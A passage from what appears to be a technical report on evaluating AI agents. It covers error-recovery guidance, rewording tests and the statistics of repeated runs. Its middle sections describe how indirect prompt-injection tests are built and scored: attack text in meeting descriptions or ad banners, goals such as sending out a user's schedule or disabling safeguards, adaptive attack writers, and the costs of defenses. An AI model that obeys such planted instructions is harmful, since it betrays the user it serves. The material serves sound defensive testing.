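Qwen3-8B never retried after a transient error in the tool's reply, but always retried when the same text was in a note. A test that put errors only in the tool's reply, as is usual, would suggest that the model can't handle brief outages. But the note also made two models keep calling tools after an unrecoverable error, until the guidance included an instruction to stop.

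Guidance in the user's message didn't help Llama-3.1-8B, which stopped in 0 of 60 cases even after Woo and colleagues added an instruction not to call any tool again. When they kept the failed call in the conversation and added a new user turn after it, the model stopped in 59 of 60. When they kept several failed calls without adding a new turn, it stopped correctly 41 times after two failures and 58 times after three. The model evidently responded more to the structure of the conversation than to the instruction.

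A second study compared ways of delivering a note with guidance on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Models took the right action more often when the failed call was kept and a new user turn was added than when the failed call was removed. The difference was 3.9 percentage points for the smaller models and 5.3 for the larger ones. Nearly all of that gain came from two Llama models, and Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse with the new turn. With Llama-3.3-70B, the share of correct stops was 95% in the usual form, 2% with the failed call removed, and 100% with the call kept and a new turn added.

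Woo and colleagues also inserted errors at 30 points in real coding sessions, using one model from each size group. After a new turn with guidance, the smaller model took the right action in 55.6% of cases and the larger one in 57.8%, compared with about 21% and 23% in the usual form. The 30 points came from only six sessions. The guidance told the models what to do, so the result measures how well they followed advice more than whether they could diagnose an error themselves.

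### Whether better delivery completes more tasks

Woo and colleagues then built the new-turn form into their engine, GeulPU, as an optional recovery layer. The layer checks a tool's reply for signs of failure, infers the kind of error from the wording, and adds the note with guidance. On ToolMaze, it raised the pass rate on explicit errors by 14.2 points for three smaller models and 10.5 points for two larger ones.

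| ToolMaze condition | Smaller models, layer off | Smaller models, layer on | Larger models, layer off | Larger models, layer on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 61.0% | 60.0% | 83.0% | 86.0% |
| Transient fault | 2.7% | 28.3% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Permanent fault | 48.3% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 62.0% |

Nearly all of the gain for the smaller models came from retrying. About half of the gain for the larger models came from permanent faults, where an agent passes just by stopping its tool calls.

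The layer often couldn't recognize the error. It gave the right guidance for 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, the wrong guidance for 3.9%, and none for the rest. When Woo and colleagues instead supplied guidance based on the exact fault they had injected, the pass rate rose another 16.8 points for the smaller models and 18.5 for the larger ones. This guidance stayed in the tool's reply, where it usually helps less, so knowing the kind of error probably mattered more than where the guidance appeared. A tool's author often knows whether a failure is temporary and can say so in the reply.

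The layer made no measurable difference on Loud/Quiet. Agreement with the reference state on explicit errors changed by −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones, and both intervals included zero. This is partly because the layer treats a missing tool as ambiguous and gives no guidance about it. Loud/Quiet also scores the final state of a long task, while the layer changes only the agent's next step after an error, which may not be enough to change that state.

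In the coding test with refused access, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the layer on, made one request each time and never invented a result file. When the service failed only twice and then recovered, Qwen3-32B passed three of its six projects without the layer and all six with it, while Qwen3-8B fell from three to two, a difference of one run.

All these tests used temperature 0, and none measured the side effects of retrying. The layer can't detect whether a tool is safe to call twice, so Woo and colleagues recommend restricting its advice to retry to calls that only read data or have protection against duplicates.

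## Reworded and hostile inputs

The tests so far used one wording for each task, and their false tool results simulated accidents, not attacks. Real users phrase the same request in many ways, and agents also read emails, web pages and documents that strangers wrote. A rewording test changes how the request is phrased but keeps the same success criteria. An injection test adds text designed to make the agent do something the user never asked for. The two tests need separate scores because the same tendency to follow instructions that helps an agent with an oddly worded request can also make it follow a stranger's instructions.

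### One task in several wordings

Rewording tests come from a software-testing method called metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) defines a metamorphic relation as a property that connects several inputs with their outputs. A tester can check this property without knowing the correct output for any single input. For example, a search for flights under 100 euros should never return more flights than the same search without a price limit.

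*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) adapts the method to agents by comparing final states. Two wordings of one task should leave the calendar in the same state, even if the agent takes different steps or writes different messages. An agent task already has a verifier, so the tester can run it on the result of each wording. This catches an agent that picks the same wrong time under both wordings, which comparing the two final states would miss.

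In the earlier example, Maya asks her calendar assistant to move Thursday's budget review with Priya to the earliest time on Friday, October 16, when both are free. The right answer is 11:30. The table shows four changes that keep this answer and a similar change that accidentally alters the task.

| Change | Keeps the task the same | Changes the task |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "Reschedule" instead of "Move" | "meeting" instead of "budget review", if Maya and Priya have two meetings on Thursday |
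| Date format | "2026-10-16" instead of "Friday" | "next Friday", which could mean October 23 |
| Irrelevant sentence | "The coffee machine is broken again." | "I have lunch at noon on Friday.", which conflicts with 11:30–12:30 |
| Correction | "on Monday, sorry, I mean Friday" | "on Friday. Actually, make it the afternoon." |

A correction within one message only tests how well the agent reads. To correct the agent mid-task, the simulated user has to send a second message. If the agent has already moved the meeting to Monday and told Priya, it has to write to her again, and a verifier that allows only one message to her will fail it. The tester can send the correction after the agent's first calendar lookup but before it changes anything, or write a separate verifier for late corrections.

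### Checking that the task stayed the same

Changing one word can alter a task. In an example from *LGMT* (2026), a model correctly concluded from "My car has four wheels" that the speaker owns a car. When "vehicle" replaced "car", that conclusion no longer followed, and the model correctly changed its answer to "Unknown". A test that required the same answer would have recorded a failure. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) also warns that a paraphrase, or even a misspelling, can accidentally change the meaning.

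Writing hundreds of variants by hand is slow, so many testers will use a local model to do it. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) filters such variants with a second model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. A variant is kept only if it follows from the original and the original follows from it. Suppose the local model drops the word "earliest" from a request, leaving "a time on Friday when we're both free". The new request follows from the original, but the original doesn't follow from the new one, so the second check fails and the variant is rejected.

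The two-way check would reject every variant that adds an irrelevant sentence, because the original request never implies a remark about, for example, the coffee machine. Checking only whether the variant implies the original would accept the variant with the coffee machine, but it would also accept the one with the lunch at noon, so a person has to read these variants.

A language model can also grade the variants. In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored a sample of 50 pairs for each of four kinds of rewording, from 1 (intent broken) to 5 (identical intent). Pairs with typos averaged 4.94. The audit reports the share of pairs that scored 1 or 2, but a tester should also reject those that scored 3. That score means a parameter or constraint has become ambiguous, which is enough to spoil a test with an exact verifier.

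The most difficult rewordings in *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) are 84 search tasks with ambiguous and misremembered details, such as a wrong detail about an anime's plot. People confirmed that each task still had the same single answer. For a few dozen private tasks, a good check is to show a colleague only the reworded request and the calendar, and ask what the calendar should look like once the request has been carried out. This should happen before the agent runs, because afterwards it is tempting to look for problems only in the variants that the agent failed.

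### How much wording matters

Rewording a prompt can greatly change a small model's score. In *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026), Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.913, exactly the paper's pass mark, on a tool task with one prompt and 0.551 with a neutral rewording. A tester who tried several prompts and reported only the best score would have made the model look ready for use.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that sensitivity to rewording varied widely between benchmarks and model families. It compared τ-bench, where customer requests lead to a narrow set of valid tool calls, with GAIA, whose questions can require open-ended web research. The paper suggests that an agent that slightly misreads a GAIA question may follow an entirely different search strategy, with each later step building on the mistake. Most models scored close to 1.0 for handling tool faults on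 τ-bench, but the paper notes that the faults tested cover only a limited range.

The tester should repeat the original wording as many times as each variant. Otherwise, ordinary variation between runs will look like sensitivity to wording. Gupta's reported drop of almost nine points with heavier rewording has the same problem.

### How to build an injection test

A prompt injection is indirect if it is hidden in material the agent reads, and direct if it is in the user's own message. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test design for indirect injections that many later studies use. Each test case pairs an ordinary user task with an attacker's goal, with separate checks on the final state for the task and the goal.

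For the calendar assistant, the attacker's goal might be to have Maya's Friday schedule sent to an outside address. The attack text could go in the description of a meeting that an outside guest created, since anyone who can invite Maya can write one. The test then has four steps:

1. Run the user task without attack text and apply the usual verifier.
2. Have Maya ask for the attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to confirm that the agent can do it.
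3. Put the attack text in the meeting description and run the user task again.
4. Apply the usual verifier, and a second one that looks for a message containing the schedule to the outside address.

If the agent can't send the schedule even when Maya asks, its failure to send it to an attacker isn't evidence that it is secure. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that AgentDojo checks whether the agent can do the attacker's task when the user requests it. The address used in the test must belong to the mock mail service, and the environment must have no network access.

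Attack text should go where an attacker could put it. In one AgentDojo task, the agent has to find Dora's email address on her website, and the attack text is in the main content of the page. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, object that Dora wouldn't attack her own visitors. They put the text in an advertising banner instead, since outsiders can buy that space.

The agent must also read the text for the test to count. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) records whether an agent encounters each injection, which depends on the order of its tool calls. The paper also describes a bug in its own grader, which counted an attack as successful if the target appeared anywhere in the record and the agent had called any action tool. An agent that moved the meeting and warned Maya about the strange address could have met both conditions. Checking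 the new messages avoids this error. It also avoids using a judge that the attack text might also deceive. Debenedetti and colleagues check the state with ordinary code for the same reason.

An agent can sometimes produce the result an attacker wants without being attacked. In *LongPIBench* (2026), GPT-4.1 did so 5% of the time in a résumé-screening task with no injection. Similarly, if a hotel wants the agent to recommend it, some agents would choose that hotel anyway. The tester should measure how often this happens in the runs without attack text.

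### Three measures, and the agent that does nothing

AgentDojo uses three measures:

- **Success without attack** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack text.
- **Success under attack** is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- **Attack success** is the share of test cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

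The rates of safe task completion and successful attacks needn't add up to 100%. In 100 cases, an agent might complete the user's task safely in 60, obey the attacker in 15, and do neither in 25, perhaps because the attack text made it stop.

Some studies define success under attack more loosely than AgentDojo, which doesn't count a run as a success if the agent was also compromised. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs and was compromised in 26.3%. These rates add up to 120.6%, so both must have happened in at least a fifth of the runs. GPT-5 often treated the injected instruction as a legitimate step of the job.

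An agent that refuses every request or crashes at startup has an attack success rate of 0%. The three measures together reveal these failures. Li and colleagues tested ten defenses on tasks that require the agent to change its plan after reading something, such as a legitimate instruction to log in first. The table shows some of their results with GPT-4o.

| Defense | Success without attack | Success under attack | Attack success |
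|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting: marks tool results as untrusted | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| DRIFT: plans first, then checks later changes to the plan | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| ProtectAI: a classifier that looks for injected instructions | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| CaMeL: turns the user's request into a fixed program | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ranking by attack success alone would put CaMeL first, even though it completed no tasks. On AgentDojo, it had achieved near-zero attack success and high task success. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, so sticking to the original plan does little to reduce task success there.

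Inaction can also be harder to see. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo with its default prompt, but some records showed that it often put off payments when the request was vague. The experiments therefore included an instruction that the agent had enough information to act. Li and colleagues likewise told their agents not to ask for confirmation. These instructions make the attack rates easier to interpret, but a tester whose real agent asks for confirmation should also test it that way, since asking may be what protects the user.

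Partially successful attacks need a separate count. One attacker goal in AgentDojo requires the agent to both book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal information. GPT-4o often did one of the two but never both, so the attack success rate was 0%.

### AgentDojo's successors

AgentDojo's first version has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals in four environments: an office workspace, Slack, travel and banking. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 test cases. Researchers still use it widely, including in several of the 2026 studies in this report, and have extended it in three main ways.

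AgentDyn puts useful instructions in the outside data, so an agent can't succeed by ignoring everything that looks like an instruction. Its 60 tasks average 7.1 steps, compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo, and form 560 test cases. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates attacks that adapt to the defense and runs them on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn. It also sorts tasks by how much the user leaves open. In AgentDyn, 18 of the 60 requests are fully specified, 30 leave some parameters open and 12 leave the action itself open. Telling good instructions from bad ones is harder when the request is open-ended, such as "do whatever the email says".

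INFUSE tests agents on the command line. It has 40 tasks, such as debugging and deploying software, and 56 attacks in file names, file contents, configuration files, archives and terminal output. Agents run real commands in a container instead of calling simulated banking or email tools. This makes it the most relevant of the three for someone testing a local coding agent.

### Results for models that run locally

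Nguyen and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on a local vLLM server with Mini-SWE-Agent, which lets the model run one shell command per turn. They used attacks meant to make the agent steal data, corrupt files, gain extra privileges, disable safeguards or install untrusted software. These are the results without defenses.

| Model | Success without attack | Success under attack | Attack success |
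|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.5% | 13.8% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.0% | 49.8% | 10.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 36.1% | 22.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 62.5% | 47.1% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 72.5% | 62.9% | 20.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 72.5% | 60.2% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.5% | 63.1% | 25.7% |

Larger models were safer within the Llama and Gemma families, but not among the Qwen models, where the smallest is also from a newer generation. Llama-3.2-3B followed many attacks even though it completed few tasks.

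GPT-4o-mini, a hosted model, judged all these runs, and its task scores look generous. Without an attack, only 10% to 32.5% of tasks passed executable tests, depending on the model. In a comparison with human graders, the judge also tended to miss successful attacks.

Results for the same model vary greatly between studies. Hofer and colleagues attacked Qwen3-4B on 80 AgentDojo cases with TAP, a method in which another language model writes and revises the attack text. About 45% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 10.4% in INFUSE. Even a plain, unoptimized instruction succeeded about 25% of the time in the Slack environment, but almost never in the workspace and travel environments.

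The gap is even wider for Llama-3.1-8B, which followed 22.0% of the attacks in INFUSE and 85.5% in *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026). Models in the latter study wrote compliance documents from product files that contained injected text, so an attack could succeed by changing what the model wrote, without any tool call. The study measured only attack success, so it can't show whether the more resistant models still wrote usable documents.

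Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the stack. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in Mini-SWE-Agent and replayed them in Claude Code or Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. Some would probably have failed on a second try in Mini-SWE-Agent too, because some of the original successes were lucky. The replayed models were all hosted, but testers of local models should also attack the stack that people will actually use.

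### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

A fixed list of attacks can prove that an agent is vulnerable but not that it is safe, because an attacker can still write an attack that isn't on the list. The measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve. Recent work on adaptive attackers suggests that the actual rate can be much higher. In *IterInject* (2026), a fixed starting attack succeeded against Qwen3.5-27B in 5 of 248 cases, and revised versions succeeded in another 157.

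In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), Qwen3-4B, running locally, resisted all 94 prompts from a fixed list. The same model followed about 45% of the attacks from Hofer and colleagues. The tests aren't directly comparable, since the first sent prompts straight to the model and the second hid its attacks in an agent's tool results. But a tester who saw only the first result could easily believe the model was safe.

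Fixed lists also become less useful over time. Li and colleagues suspect that many newer models were trained on widely used attack templates, including the one that AgentDojo made popular. A newer model might therefore score better on AgentDojo simply because it recognizes that template.

The measured success rate also depends on how the tester combines several attempts. In the study by Hofer and colleagues, reusable attacks against GPT-5 succeeded in only 4.7% of runs, but over four separate searches for an attack, at least one attempt succeeded in 30% of cases. The second figure is closer to the real risk because attackers can keep trying. A tester should report both figures and the number of attempts.

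### Whether a local model can write the attacks

A tester who wants adaptive attacks without sending anything to a hosted service needs a local model to write them. The best evidence on whether this works comes from two hosted models. Hofer and colleagues ran TAP with GPT-5 and then the smaller GPT-5-mini as the attack writer, using both attacks written for one case and reusable attacks that had to work across many tasks.

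| Target and type of attack | GPT-5 writes | GPT-5-mini writes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, one case | 44.6% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, reusable | 45.2% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5, one case | 4.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5, reusable | 4.7% | 0.4% |

The weaker writer was still useful for attacking a small model on a known case, but it was much worse at finding reusable attacks. A tester who used only GPT-5-mini to write attacks would have concluded that GPT-5 was almost immune to reusable ones. Neither writer ran locally, so these figures don't show how well an open-weight model would write attacks. Some models also refuse to write attacks, and the tester should count those refusals separately from attacks that the agent resisted.

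Developing attacks on a small local model and then trying them on a stronger one doesn't work well either. Hofer and colleagues used another method, GCG, to optimize attacks on Qwen3-4B. These attacks succeeded 25% to 36% of the time on Qwen3-32B, but less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found a similar asymmetry. On average, attacks also succeeded on other models for 82.5% of the tasks where they had succeeded on GPT-5, compared with 39.1% of the tasks where they had succeeded on DeepSeek-R1.

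A local generator is therefore a reasonable way to look for weaknesses in a local agent of similar strength. If it finds no weaknesses in a stronger agent, the tester has learned very little. The tester could have a stronger hosted model write attacks against a copy of the environment that contains only invented data. The provider would still see the tool descriptions, but not the real calendar.

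The generator also needs a reliable signal of success. In the TAP experiments, GPT-5-mini judged the attacks during the search, but only 52.3% of those it labeled successful against Qwen3-4B had succeeded. A local tester already has a verifier for the attacker's goal and should use it for the final count.

### What defenses cost on open-weight models

Nguyen and colleagues tested defenses on a subset of cases where attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time on average across five models. Adding explicit instructions to resist injections reduced that rate to 14.3%. The instructions raised task success by 8.6 points for GPT-4o-mini but lowered it by 16.9 points for the open-weight Gemma-3-12B. Putting labeled markers around everything the agent read reduced average attack success by 32.5 points, but lowered task success by 18.3 points for Gemma and 3.6 for GPT-4o-mini. A defense that barely affects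 task success on a hosted model may therefore reduce it substantially on a local one.

A defense that works on one model can fail on another. In AgentDyn, Spotlighting reduced attack success on GPT-4o by about ten points, but on Llama-3.3-70B attack success rose from 11.9% to 14.9%. Llama-3.3-70B's task success without attack stayed at 10%.

Training the model to resist injections looks more promising. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained this way, completed 55.0% of AgentDyn's tasks without attack and 53.4% under attack, compared with 10.0% and 6.2% for the original model. Attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the original. At 4 bits, the model's weights need about 35 GB, which is too much for a 32 GB graphics card but fits on a machine with more shared memory. Li and colleagues used one generic attack by default and describe their attacks as relatively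 weak against the latest models, so an adaptive attacker might succeed considerably more than 9% of the time.

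## Repeated runs and statistical error

Success rates in agent tests are estimates, because the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. A tester needs several runs of each task to find out whether an agent can repeat a success, but mostly needs more tasks to find out whether a fault lowers the agent's score.

### How much identical runs differ

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repair tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran the set ten times with each of 12 agent configurations, for 60,000 task attempts in total. The configurations combined three open-weight models, two agent stacks and two temperature settings. Depending on the configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

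Temperature 0 didn't remove the variation. In one stack, Qwen3-32B's scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% at temperature 0 on a local vLLM server. Two of its runs on the same task began with the same 93 tokens, then differed slightly in the wording of the model's reasoning. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and solved the task.

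Setting the temperature to 0 can also change how well the agent performs. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at 0. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against adjusting the temperature just to reduce variance.

Scores on small private test sets vary more between runs. The typical standard deviation between the ten scores was 1.5 points with 500 tasks. With 30 similar tasks, it would be about √(500/30) ≈ 4 times as large, or about 6 points. In AgBench, repeated runs of 60 tasks differed by up to six successes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the spread on one's own setup before calling a difference an improvement.

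A few runs are also not enough to rank agents whose scores are close. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. They ran six combinations of agent and open-weight model 52 times each and scored the resulting programs on flights the agents had never seen. The typical standard deviation of the scores within a combination was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst averages. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker combination ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. The study used a single task and hosted models, so the numbers may not carry over to other tasks.

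### The probability of succeeding every time

An average success rate of 75% could mean that an agent occasionally fails each task, or that it always fails a quarter of the tasks. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k to distinguish these cases. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k independent runs of a task, averaged over tasks. The similarly named pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k runs, which is more relevant when failed attempts do no harm.

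If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimate for that task is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If 6 of 8 runs succeed and k = 4, there are 70 ways to choose four runs, and 15 of them contain only successes, so the estimate is 15/70 ≈ 0.21.

Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power gives (6/8)⁴ = 0.32, but this method overestimates on average. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that it is equivalent to drawing runs with replacement, so it can count the same success more than once.

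Eight runs give only a very rough estimate of an agent's reliability on a single task. If the true success rate is 75%, Milletarì and Kundu's variance formula gives the estimate of pass^4 a standard error of 0.29. If all eight runs succeed, the estimate is 1 and its calculated standard error is 0, but an agent that fails 30% of the time would still succeed in all eight about 6% of the time. The estimates become useful when averaged over many tasks.

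The formula needs at least k runs of each task. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) estimates pass^k from fewer runs by modeling how success rates vary across tasks. On math and science questions, this method estimated pass^60 from five or ten runs much more accurately than the shortcut did. But with 30 tasks and five runs each, the confidence intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide. The paper recommends the formula whenever there are enough runs, so a tester who wants pass^4 should run each task at least four times.

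For a whole test set, the tester should compute pass^k for each task and then average the results, because raising the overall success rate to the power k is correct only if every task is equally hard. Suppose agent A succeeds 70% of the time on every task, while agent B always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and never on the rest. Pass^2 is then 49% for A and 60% for B, but squaring B's overall success rate would give 36%.

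| Agent | Average success | pass^4 | Average success to the fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 24% | 24% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 13% |

Agent B has the lower average but is much more dependable on the tasks it can do. A company could give it only those tasks, whereas agent A might fail on any task. Real results show a similar effect. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in one of the stacks that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, and its pass^5 was 15.5%. If it had had the same 34.4% chance of success on every task, independently in each run, its pass^5 would have been only 0.5%.

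### Consistent steps and correct results

Pass^k doesn't measure how an agent reaches its result. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured whether agents repeat their steps. Six models, including the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, ran 19 office tasks ten times each at temperature 1.0, for 1,140 runs. The tasks included looking up contacts, scheduling meetings, calculating stock values, and vague requests such as getting the user ready for an investor call. Ten simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so they added no variation.

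The study has two main measures, each from 0 to 1. Tool-sequence similarity compares the ordered lists of tool names that two runs called. It counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into the other, divides by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from 1. If one run searches, schedules and emails while another only searches and emails, the similarity is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. Argument consistency is the share of argument values that two runs have in common at each step.

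Across runs, the agents mostly took the same steps (tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87) but varied more in details such as search terms (argument consistency averaged 0.69). Argument consistency was 0.52 for vague requests, compared with 0.72 for the other tasks. Fewer than 5% of final messages matched exactly, so a test that requires the agent's answer to match a saved one word for word would fail nearly every time.

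Yagubyan also found that agents with consistent tool sequences were correct more often. The success rate was 90.2% in the group with high sequence similarity and 61.2% in the group with low similarity. These groups are halves according to the text but thirds according to a figure. Argument consistency had no clear relation to success.

The link between tool sequences and success is weaker than those percentages suggest. The correlation was only 0.32, and its p-value fits a sample of 76 combinations of model and task, which would be four models on 19 tasks instead of all six. Because the models shared the same tasks, the combinations aren't independent, and Yagubyan acknowledges that a statistical model with task effects would have been more appropriate. Ten runs also measure consistency imprecisely. Scores from the two halves of the runs had a correlation of 0.66, and Yagubyan recommends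 at least 30 runs in future work.

Hard tasks may cause agents both to vary their actions and to fail, which could explain much of the link between inconsistency and failure. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) examined this with 8,000 runs of four models on 200 research questions. Agents were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they used at most two different action sequences in ten runs, and 41% to 65% where they used four or more. After accounting for difficulty, the link was weaker for all four models and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents were consistent but wrong on 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model.

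Inconsistent steps across runs are therefore a good reason to read a trajectory, but checking for consistency can't replace a verifier. Consistency is even less useful as a score in fault tests, because an agent often has to take different steps to recover from a broken tool.

### ReliabilityBench

Gupta's ReliabilityBench combines repetition, rewording and faults in a "reliability surface", R(k, ε, λ), which is the average pass^k when the tester rewords requests with strength ε and injects faults at level λ. The surface can reveal weaknesses that separate tests miss, such as when an agent handles odd wording and timeouts separately but fails when it meets both.

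The experiment covered only a small part of the surface. It always used two runs, with three levels of rewording and two levels of faults. Light rewording (ε = 0.1) changed synonyms, date formats and the order of constraints. Medium rewording (ε = 0.2) added paraphrases, irrelevant remarks and corrections. Gupta defined a heavy level but did not test it. At the higher fault level (λ = 0.2), the injector was set to disturb 17.5% of tool calls.

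The 20 tasks were split evenly among scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and programs checked the final state. Two cloud models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each ran in two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion adds reflection on failures. Each model had 20 tasks × 3 rewording levels × 2 fault levels × 2 designs × 2 runs = 480 episodes, Gupta's term for runs. Another 320 episodes tested types of fault separately, for a total of 1,280.

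With medium rewording, Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1%. GPT-4o ended at 88.8% and cost 82 times as much. Each of Gemini's percentages covers 160 episodes, eight per task, so it went from 155 successes to 141. Two tasks that always failed after rewording would account for 16 failures, more than the whole drop of 14. The totals therefore can't show whether Gemini is generally sensitive to wording or whether a couple of rewordings were unusually hard or accidentally changed the task.

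The smaller claims depend on even fewer episodes. These are the results of the separate tests of fault types.

| Faults injected | Successes out of 80 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 79 | 98.75% |
| Partial replies only | 78 | 97.5% |
| Mixture | 77 | 96.25% |
| Rate limits only | 75 | 93.75% |

Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage because the success rate with them is 2.5 points lower than with the mixture. That is a difference of two episodes. Even the largest gap in the table, four episodes, would arise by chance about one time in five if all the episodes were independent. The episodes aren't independent, because each row consists of four runs of the same 20 tasks.

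The evidence that the simpler agent recovers better is also weak. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, a difference of 14 percentage points with a 95% interval of about ±17, which includes zero. The results by domain also don't fit the stated experimental design. In travel, 87.5% of runs succeeded and 75% of tasks succeeded twice, which is possible with four tasks but not with five.

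### More runs or more tasks

Running the same 20 tasks again gives a better estimate for those tasks, but it says nothing about how the agent would do on others. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of error. For M tasks with N runs each, the variance of the average success rate is:

(variance of the true success rates between tasks) / M + (average run-to-run variance within a task) / (N × M)

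Running each task more times reduces only the error that comes from variation between runs of the same task. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs each, the average success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating all 400 runs as independent would understate the standard error as 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure.

The table applies the formula to an agent whose true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, as in their example.

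| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 11.2 points |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 7.6 points |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 6.8 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |

A hundred tasks with one run each give a better estimate than 20 tasks with 20 runs each, at a quarter of the machine time. But writing another 80 tasks with good verifiers takes much longer than starting another 80 runs. More runs are enough if the tester only wants to know how an agent does on a fixed set of tasks, such as the five requests customers make most often.

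Different wordings of a task also belong in the same group. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calculates its uncertainty by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, instead of individual paraphrases. A tester can do the same by drawing tasks at random with replacement, keeping every run and wording of each, recalculating the score, and repeating the process a few thousand times. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, includes clustered and paired comparisons.

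### Comparing each task with and without faults

A fault test should run the same tasks with and without faults. Some tasks are much harder than others, and comparing each task with itself keeps that difference from affecting the result. Iannillo and colleagues did this with MCP-Injector by matching each fault run with a pass-through run of the same task and seed.

Suppose the tester runs 100 tasks once without faults and once with the first tool call timing out. The agent passes 80 tasks without the fault and 70 with it. Fifteen tasks change from pass to fail, 5 change from fail to pass, and 80 stay the same. The drop is 10 points, and its standard error is:

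√[(0.15 + 0.05 − 0.10²) / 100] = 0.044

The 95% interval is the drop plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 10 ± 8.5 points. If the two conditions had used different tasks, the margin would have been about ±12 points, and the tester couldn't have ruled out that the fault had no effect.

An exact McNemar test checks the same thing using only the tasks whose results changed. If 20 tasks changed and split 15 to 5, the test calculates how often 20 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly, which is about 4% of the time. Iannillo and colleagues used this test when the number of tool-bypass runs in the OpenAI stack rose from 3 to 9. The p-value was 0.07, so the increase may have been chance.

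Before starting, the tester should work out how many tasks would reliably detect the expected drop. The usual target is 80% power, meaning that the test would find a real drop of that size four times out of five. For a paired comparison, the approximate number is:

tasks = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (share that changes − drop²) / drop²

For a 10-point drop with 20% of tasks changing, this gives 7.84 × 0.19 / 0.01 ≈ 149 tasks. With only 100 tasks, the test would miss such a drop more than a third of the time. An unpaired test would need about 290 tasks in each condition.

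Estimating the share of tasks whose results change requires a pilot test. A good pilot runs the fault-free condition twice, because some tasks will switch between pass and fail even when nothing else changes. If 10 tasks switch in each direction between those two runs, most of the changes in the fault test are probably ordinary variation too.

When each task has several runs per condition, the tester can calculate one difference in pass rate per task. A task that passes 4 of 5 runs without faults and 2 of 5 with them has a difference of −40 percentage points. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. This keeps repeated runs from counting as extra tasks. These calculations assume an accurate verifier, since a judge's errors would widen the confidence intervals.

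### Reruns that add no evidence

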